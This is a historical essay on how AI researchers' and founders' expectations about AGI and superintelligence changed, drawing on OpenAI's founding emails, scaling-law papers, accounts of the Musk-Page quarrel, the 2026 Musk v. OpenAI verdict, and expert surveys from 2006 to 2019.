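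The first researchers gave up money to join. OpenAI initially offered each of them a salary of $175,000. A few hours before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised every salary by $100,000. According to a February 2016 email from Brockman, Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. His decision to join OpenAI anyway is better evidence of commitment than anything in the announcement, but he could have wanted to build AGI, to publish freely or to work with Sutskever, and OpenAI's offer also included Y Combinator stock.

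### Sutskever on a hard takeoff

In January 2016 somebody whose name is blacked out in the published email wrote to Musk that making AI open source could be "very dangerous", and linked to a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the post's argument like this:

1. Suppose that a hard takeoff occurs.
2. Suppose also that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.
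3. If OpenAI publishes everything, it becomes easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI.
4. That AI would then undergo a hard takeoff.

Sutskever did not dispute any of this. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as AI came closer, though sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. So in 2016 Sutskever, who had just left Google, treated the possibility of a hard takeoff as a good enough reason to plan for secrecy. But he was restating someone else's argument and didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, so he may not have expected one.

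### Missing ideas in February 2016

Musk was more impatient than Sutskever. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that he was surprised how long researchers were taking to "figure out concepts", because it didn't sound "super hard". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably more than 10%, though perhaps not above 50%.

Sutskever corrected him that morning, writing that solving concepts would not be enough. Machines also had to learn without labels, apply what they learned on one task to others and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote, adding that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He wrote that top people produce powerful ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were "very worth getting" but played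 "a less important role".

In this exchange Musk expected AGI sooner than the researcher did, so his emails may not reflect what OpenAI's scientists believed, but they still help date ideas. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That sounds like the "singleton" plan that Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography ascribes to Demis Hassabis. Musk was a rival and may have been unfair, but his email shows that people already associated the idea with DeepMind by early 2016.

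### AlphaGo

Less than three weeks after Sutskever's email, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in Seoul. Computers had taken much longer to become strong at Go than at chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, guessed in 2014 that beating a top player might take another ten years.

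David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues at DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in January 2016. It combined deep learning, reinforcement learning and search:

1. A "policy network" studied about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the program adjusted the copy to make the winner's moves more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
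3. A "value network" learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play, to estimate which side would win.
4. During a match, the program searched ahead. The policy network suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250. To judge the positions they led to, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast simulated game.
5. It played the move that it had examined most often.

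AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

People who already expected AGI took AlphaGo's win as support for their view. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that self-play was a "credible path" for OpenAI and that AlphaGo had helped to validate it. AlphaGo showed that a machine could surpass the best humans by practising against itself, not only by imitating them. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of perfectly realistic practice games. Nobody can practise running a company or curing a disease that way. The match was therefore strong evidence that forecasts about AI could be too pessimistic, but much weaker evidence about how close AGI was.

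### Sutskever turns to hardware in 2017

By the summer of 2017, Sutskever was writing about hardware very differently. The table compares his emails, which OpenAI released in December 2024, with a conference talk he gave while still at Google.

| Date | On hardware | On ideas |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014, talk | A very big network and a large dataset guarantee success | The training method already exists |
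| February 2016 | Clusters help but matter less than ideas | "Key ideas" are missing |
| June 2017 | 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly | Self-play is a key path to AGI |
| July 2017 | If computers are too slow, "no amount of cleverness" will produce AGI | Several key ideas are still missing, but enough hardware will lead people to them |

He explained his reasoning in the July email, "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been the right approach all along but needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs had consistently come from networks that took between seven and ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and enlarge the network when experiments run faster. In his view, hardware speed therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible at any time. He compared AI to physics,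 where no one can find out how the universe works if the particle accelerator is too small.

Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster each year for four or five years, for a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have enough compute to produce AGI with the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find. That puts the earliest date for AGI between 2023 and 2025, close to the year Shane Legg had long thought most likely. Sutskever also saw reason to believe that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

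In both emails he thought that ideas were missing and that computers might be too slow, but he changed his view of their relative importance and gave a technical reason. He wrote that a large cluster used to help only with running many experiments at once, whereas researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of graphics chips to run one experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. If so, clusters had been less important in 2016. But he exaggerated the contrast, since Google Brain had trained its cat-detecting network, a single very large experiment, on 1,000 machines in three days in 2011.

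The purpose of each email probably also affected its emphasis. In February 2016, Sutskever stressed that the best people produce the ideas, just after Musk had urged OpenAI to find the best people in the world. In July 2017, Sutskever stressed hardware when he was asking to increase OpenAI's graphics chips from 600 to 5,000. He may have fully believed both points, but neither email was a neutral statement of his views.

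His short-term forecasts were often right about what would happen but too optimistic about when, which gives some idea of how seriously to take his long-term ones. In June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI would master the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month, and it took two. He expected a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by that September, but this took until October 2019. He expected to "completely solve" the problem of images altered to fool a neural network by the end of August, but researchers were still working on it years later. He thought that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of these had happened by July 2020, though AI did prove such theorems and win such competitions some years later.

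### Later accounts of Sutskever's belief in scale

People now often describe Sutskever as having always believed that larger networks would lead to AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, his doctoral supervisor, has recalled him repeating that networks would work better if people just made them bigger. Sutskever encouraged this view in December 2024, when the same conference gave his 2014 paper an award. He showed his old slides and described their conclusion, that a big dataset and a very big network guarantee success, as the scaling hypothesis.

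The slides are a genuine record of Sutskever's early enthusiasm for large networks, but his claim in them fell short of predicting AGI. Neurons are slow, so in a tenth of a second they can fire only about ten times in a row. Sutskever argued that a large network with ten layers should therefore be able to do anything a person can do in that time, which includes recognising a face but not proving a theorem.

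Fourteen months after the talk, Sutskever told Musk that key ideas were missing. In 2017, the method he expected to scale was mainly self-play. He called it "magical" because competing agents always face opponents at their own level, and wrote that the solution was for them to become more intelligent "without bound". This is one of the clearest statements in the emails by a researcher that his own work could lead to superintelligence. His two long emails of mid-2017 contain almost nothing about predicting text, the method by which language models learn, although later accounts tend to connect his belief in scale with those models.

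Researchers could believe in AGI without having thought carefully about it. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote about AGI arriving within several years. Two months later, during a quarrel over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, he and Brockman told Musk and Altman in an email that because success had seemed so hubristic, "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success." They compared their attitude to that of AI experts who dismissed safety because they didn't really believe they would build AGI. The admission is easier to believe because it reflected badly on them.

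### What the Dota project showed

An OpenAI system beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota on 11 August 2017. That night Musk called it "the triggering event" for the organisation's next step, which meant setting up a company that could raise more money. The full game has five players on each side and lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the system for playing it, lost to professional teams in August 2018 but beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019.

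In June 2018, OpenAI first described OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. The researchers wrote that people in reinforcement learning, including themselves, had generally believed that such long games would need fundamentally new methods. Instead, an existing algorithm had worked once they ran it on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, which let it play 180 years of games against itself every day. This is unusually good evidence of a change in belief, because the researchers described their old view and admitted it was wrong while the change was still recent.

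In its March 2024 post OpenAI dated its discovery that AGI would need "vast quantities of compute" to early 2017. The published emails roughly fit that date, although none from the first months of that year contains the argument, which first appears in detail in Sutskever's update of 12 June. Altman was already negotiating for cheap compute in September 2016, when Microsoft offered $60 million worth for $10 million. The founders probably came to this view over a year or more and later remembered it as a single realisation.

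In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI could happen within ten years. He listed this under fundraising, so he was describing what potential donors and investors would accept. It was still a large change from 2009, when the AAAI panel thought the public needed reassurance that radical outcomes were unlikely.

### From a belief in scale to a formula

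Sutskever had argued for hardware from examples. Other researchers began to measure what it bought. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on steadily larger amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each case the error followed a power law over a wide range:

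error = a constant × (amount of data)^(−β)

The exponent β ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. At 0.07, ten times as much data cuts the error by 15%. At 0.35, it cuts it by 55%. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent, so adding data still cut the error by the same percentage. The paper presented these results as a way to plan research and computer systems, and did not argue that AGI was close.

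In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's blog. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold between the ImageNet winner and AlphaGo Zero. That rate is about elevenfold a year, close to the tenfold yearly growth in hardware speed that Sutskever had forecast, but much of the growth came from people buying more chips and running them for longer, which can't continue once the money runs out. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend was a good reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

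The best-known measurement came in January 2020 from Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law when they increased the size of the network, the amount of text or the compute, provided that the other two did not hold it back. When they divided the compute in the best way between a larger network and more training, the formula was approximately:

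loss = a constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A model that is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words has a loss of 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. An 11% cut brings this to 2.67, which corresponds to choosing among about 14 words. The next 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again, and halving the loss takes about a million times the original compute.

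The formula let a company predict the loss of a large training run from smaller runs, which made it reasonable to spend a great deal on one. It doesn't show that scaling would lead to superintelligence. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the formula doesn't connect a particular loss to a particular ability. A model could reduce its loss by getting better at punctuation or at physics. Loss also can't fall to zero, because even a very good model can't always predict the next word, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off at some point.

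A language model trained on human writing might exceed the writers, contrary to a common objection, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports the result of an experiment has already seen it, while a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. Reaching a low enough loss might therefore require more than human ability. The measurements could not show whether more compute would bring the loss that low before the trend flattened. Even a machine that reached human level in this way might not set off an intelligence explosion.

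Scaling laws therefore mainly support the claim that a researcher's own work leads to AGI.

### Amodei's account of his early belief in compute

Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu under Andrew Ng in 2014 and 2015, moved to Google and then to OpenAI, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In interviews since 2023, he has said he noticed at Baidu that speech systems kept improving with more data, larger networks and longer training, and later came to think this was true of AI in general. He says he set out the idea in about 2017 in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

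That document would settle what he believed and when, but he does not appear to have published it, and it is not among the emails OpenAI released in two batches in 2024. Until it is published, we have only his later account of what it says, and he has a strong interest in having been right early.

A paper from December 2015 supports the first part of Amodei's story. He and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Speech 2*, on a speech recognition system that they trained on about 12,000 hours of English speech. They reported that each tenfold increase in data cut the rate of wrong words by roughly 40%. Amodei had therefore seen a regular benefit from scale before he joined OpenAI, but the paper gives no sign that he expected the same pattern to lead to AGI.

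*AI and Compute* shows that he took the wider idea seriously by May 2018. He says the important change happened in the two and a half years between the earlier record and that paper. His account fits both records, and it is more modest than it might have been, because he says he first wondered whether the pattern applied only to speech. But someone who knew in 2023 that scaling had worked could easily remember a suspicion from 2015 or 2017 as a conviction.

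### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Musk has given a more personal explanation for OpenAI's existence. He says that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Page said very little in public about machines more intelligent than people, but if Musk's account is accurate, he expected them and welcomed them.

The earliest detailed version of the exchange between Musk and Page is in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark, who writes as an eyewitness, sets it in July 2015 at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, California. In his telling, Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarises the exchange as one between Musk's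 interest in AI safety and Page's "digital utopianism".

Two accounts give different years for a passionate debate at Musk's birthday party. *The control key* (2023), a TIME article drawn from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places it in Napa Valley in 2013. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), places it at his 44th birthday party, a three-day gathering in July 2015.

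Musk then told the story under oath in April 2026. He testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. The fullest wording is in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk was describing a 2015 meeting, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls it only "a discussion".

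| Account | When and where | What Page reportedly said |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | July 2015, party in Napa Valley | "Speciesist"; free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well |
| Isaacson, 2023 | 2013, birthday party in Napa Valley | It would not matter if machines surpassed people |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015, birthday party in Napa Valley | "Specieist" |
| Musk's testimony, 2026 | 2015, no place in the reports | "Speciesist"; human extinction would be fine if AI survived |

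Musk and Page argued about AI more than once, so Isaacson may be describing a different evening. But the birthday party, the Napa Valley setting and the subject all match, so it is more likely that one of the dates is wrong, and 2015 has better support. Page was also still praising Musk in 2014, when, according to Fortune (2023), he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity because going to Mars to "back up humanity" was a worthy goal. They could still have quarreled earlier, but Page's support for that goal is hard to reconcile with not minding whether humanity survived.

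All the versions agree that Page defended the interests of digital minds, but they differ on how he regarded human extinction. In Tegmark's version, Page expected things to go well. Musk's sworn testimony is the only version in which Page said outright that extinction would be acceptable. Musk may have heard a remark that Tegmark didn't, or he may have come to remember what he thought Page's view implied as something Page said. People can do this honestly after telling a story many times, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this one "oft-told". Musk was also recalling the conversation eleven years later, and testifying under oath would not have made his memory more accurate.

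Tegmark is the best witness because he wrote his account within about two years of the events, long before the lawsuit. He wasn't neutral, though, because he was Musk's friend and Musk had pledged $10 million for AI safety research through the institute Tegmark co-founded.

Musk also testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." If the quarrel took place in July 2015, this can't be right, because the emails show that Altman had proposed a rival to Google on 25 May and that Musk had agreed to his plan on 24 June. An earlier argument with Page may well have made Musk receptive to the proposal, and the insult may have hardened his resolve.

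The accounts also give different reasons for the end of Musk's friendship with Page. Musk once called the insult "the last straw". In court he said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google, which happened at the end of 2015. Fortune also treats the recruitment as the real cause.

Page does not appear to have answered in public. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) wrote in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that CNN had asked Google for comment, and they reported no reply. Page rarely gives interviews, so his silence isn't an admission. He probably said in 2015 that digital minds might rightly succeed people, which would mean that he accepted machines beyond the human level as a real prospect. Without hearing from him, nobody can say how soon he expected them or whether he would have been content for people to disappear.

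### What the 2026 verdict decided

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

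The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, jurors first had to decide whether the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment had been brought too late. If they answered yes, they did not go on to consider whether OpenAI had done what Musk alleged. One of OpenAI's lawyers told reporters that the jury had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", but that was his interpretation, and jurors were not asked to decide that question.

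The jurors also did not have to decide who first thought of OpenAI, whether Page insulted Musk, or what any founder believed about AGI, so the verdict doesn't make either side's recollections more reliable. Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about the risk of human extinction, but the judge limited that testimony. The trial contributed to the history of these beliefs mainly by bringing out documents that the people involved had never expected strangers to read.

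Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, but Mondaq, writing after 10 August 2026, reported that Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. His remaining claims, which concern competition between AI companies, and OpenAI's claims against him were still before the court. The judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

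## What surveys of researchers recorded from 2006 to 2019

Surveys are a good check on the stories people often tell about what "everyone" in AI thought about AGI in the 2000s and 2010s, because the answers have dates and nobody can revise them afterwards. But the surveys had different respondents and differently worded questions, and those differences often affected the answers more than the year did.

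### Two conference polls, 2006 and 2009

In 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name, and voted on a series of questions with wireless handsets. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some of them. One question was about the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 expected it within 50 years.

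Forty-one percent of the voters appeared to think AGI was impossible. This view contradicts the conjecture on which the original Dartmouth workshop was based, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes that conjecture from the workshop's proposal.

The "never" vote probably overstates the disbelief, however. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Two other votes at the conference support the second caution. Only 21% said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said the same of the brain's architecture. AI Impacts could not find out how many people attended, so the response rate is unknown.

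In 2009, the year of the AAAI panel's sceptical report, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to participants at an AGI conference. Only 21 people answered, and their answers were not anonymous. Müller and Bostrom, who summarise the results, could not find out the response rate. The respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation as convincingly as a person) by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

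These dates are far earlier than those from Dartmouth because the respondents were attending a conference on AGI, and people who attend such conferences usually believe in AGI. Views across the field had not changed in the three years between the surveys.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and within 30 years. The table gives the medians.

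| Group | Answered | 50% chance of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
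| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The bottom row is a misleading summary of the field because the AGI group supplied 42% of the answers. That group lowered the combined date to 2040, although the median in every other group was 2048 or later. It also raised the combined chance of superintelligence within 30 years to 75%. The most-cited authors are the best guide to the mainstream, but there were only 29 of them.

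Some respondents also gave very late dates, which the medians do not show. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and the average date for a 50% chance was 2081. About 4% of respondents said the probability would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these "never" answers out of the medians and averages.

Respondents also chose the research approaches they thought might contribute most to human-level AI, and could pick more than one. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Most of the answers arrived in the months after the ImageNet result of 2012, so some researchers did not immediately see deep learning as the route to AGI. Nearly half of the AGI group chose copying a whole brain, but none of the most-cited authors did.

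Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. Two of the three were from the most-cited group, and they expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but three replies are too few to rule out a bias in who responded.

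### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he wrote to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, most of them senior researchers, and 80 replied (41%). His question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He offered four answers:

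| Answer | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two answers and reported that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

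He objected that Bostrom's book relied on groups such as the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association. But the Greek association gave the same median date as the most-cited authors, so it hardly distorted the result. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) made the stronger objection that the largest group came from a conference on AGI and had been the most eager to reply.

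Allan Dafoe, who worked on the next large survey, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine. They pointed out that he had not asked the Fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell, who was worried about the danger, had answered "more than 25 years".

The two surveys barely conflict. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. A typical author in Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and expected superintelligence later still, so that author would have chosen "more than 25 years". Even a typical member of the AGI group would probably have chosen it, because that group's date for human-level AI was 2040 and it gave superintelligence only a 15% chance of following within two years.

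Etzioni's format also didn't record how uncertain each Fellow was. Suppose one Fellow gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 60% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving, while another was certain it would take a thousand years. Both would have picked "more than 25 years", though only the first had reason to worry about it soon.

Müller and Bostrom had asked how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. On average, the most-cited authors gave a 21% chance that the effect would be bad, including an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe. Nothing in Etzioni's poll suggested that the Fellows would have answered differently. But his respondents were more eminent than Müller and Bostrom's, and a quarter of them thought superintelligence would never come, which is good evidence that many senior researchers still rejected the idea outright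 in 2016.

### The 2016 survey: all tasks or all jobs

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so strong views about AGI were less likely to influence who replied. Those who answered had fewer citations and less experience than those who didn't, but neither factor predicted the dates they forecast.

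Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than AGI, since a machine could do practically everything a person can without being better and cheaper at all of it. Together, the respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey.

A smaller group, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away, in 2138. The two results are hard to reconcile:

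1. A job consists of tasks.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job better and more cheaply too.
3. Every job should therefore be automatable no later than every task.
4. Respondents put the date for jobs 77 years later.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording or presentation. Respondents received their questions at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same opinions.

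Nobody knows exactly what caused the gap between the answers about tasks and jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in later surveys and gives several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

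The answers about the job of AI researcher are especially odd. The median estimate of the time until that job is automated ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Yet AI research was among the tasks that respondents expected machines to do better than people within 45 years.

A third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when machines would reach this level, so many may not have had a settled opinion.

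A second framing effect appeared when Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and others how probable the event was within a given number of years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, but the first question reliably produces earlier dates. In the 2023 repeat, the 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away under the first question and 34 years away under the second. The published date combines the two because no one knows which is more accurate.

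The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The usual curve assumes that human-level AI will certainly arrive eventually, so it cannot properly represent the view of someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The dates from this survey are therefore poor evidence of whether researchers thought AGI was possible.

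One researcher might now recall that colleagues in 2016 thought AGI was more than a century away, and another that they expected it in about 45 years. Both memories could be accurate, because people were answering different questions.

### Expectations about what would follow

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked separately what would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within 30 years. The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom three years earlier had given similar answers, 5% and 50%, to a differently worded question. The typical respondent in both surveys doubted that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, but thought it about as likely as not within 30.

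Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about a version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI did nearly all research and development. In 2016, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it was probably wrong. The AAAI panel of 2009 may also have been divided.

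On another question, the median answer was a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in technology worldwide within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Both figures were the same in 2022 and 2023. Researchers' views on what would follow human-level AI had hardly changed by 2023, even though their expected dates for it had changed considerably.

### The 2019 survey and the people who answered twice

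*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an autumn 2019 survey of authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS). Of 2,652 people, 524 (20%) responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, they got 2058 instead of the published 2061, so the median barely changed between the surveys.

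The questions differed, however. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level AI as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply, so an unchanged date might mean that researchers had come to expect slightly slower progress. AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that such rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own.

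Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original wording. They got 84 replies and could match 49 forecasts to ones the same people made in 2016. In this group the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that they expected AGI sooner than before. In the same period OpenAI's leaders had decided that enough compute could lead to AGI within years.

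These 49 pairs of forecasts are unusually valuable because each pair comes from the same person, not from different samples. Asking these researchers today to recall their 2016 answers could also directly test them for hindsight bias.

Expectations about nearer goals did change. For 13 of 18 milestones, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than those in 2016. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, even though respondents in 2019 were asked when someone would do it and those in 2016 only when it would be feasible. But people who gave early dates for milestones did not tend to give early dates for human-level AI. Many researchers had apparently noticed that language models were improving but did not conclude that AGI was closer.

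Forecasts of the milestones were sometimes too pessimistic. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark in March 2020. But they expected about four milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were.

### Researchers at companies

None of these surveys reports a separate forecast date for researchers in industry. Müller and Bostrom asked about people's academic discipline but not their employer. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21%, or about 75 people, worked in industry, with some in both. Researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI could therefore have held very different views from everyone else without changing the overall result much.

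Zhang and colleagues came closest to a comparison by testing whether working in academia predicted when a person expected human-level AI. In their fullest analysis, academics expected it to take about 19% longer, but the 95% margin of error runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer. They found no clear difference, but they could easily have missed a large one. Academics were also more likely to answer the survey.

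In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared the views of researchers in academia and industry on whether human-level AI would be good or bad. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

These surveys can therefore refute the claim that most machine learning researchers in 2016 expected AGI within twenty years, but not the same claim about researchers at DeepMind.

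### Whether the dates moved during the 2010s

| Survey | Who answered | What they were dating | Median or combined 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Dartmouth conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2009 | AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | Most-cited AI authors | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| 2016 | AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | After 2041 |
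| 2016 | Machine learning authors | Doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | Machine learning authors | Doing every job better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2019 | Machine learning authors | Doing over 90% of paid tasks better than the median worker | 2060 |

The dates in this table are later for the 2016 survey than for the 2013 one, even though DeepMind's Atari system and AlphaGo appeared in those years. Grace and colleagues asked about much more capable AI than Müller and Bostrom had, which could explain the difference without any change of opinion. Zhang and colleagues, who knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972, did find that the newer ones tended to give later dates.

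Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts Walsh polled in 2017 gave a median date of 2061, and the roboticists 2065. Walsh had thought, though, that the success of deep learning might bring the dates forward.

Forecasts also varied with who was surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, polled people at three conferences in 2018 and found that forecasts differed significantly between conferences. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

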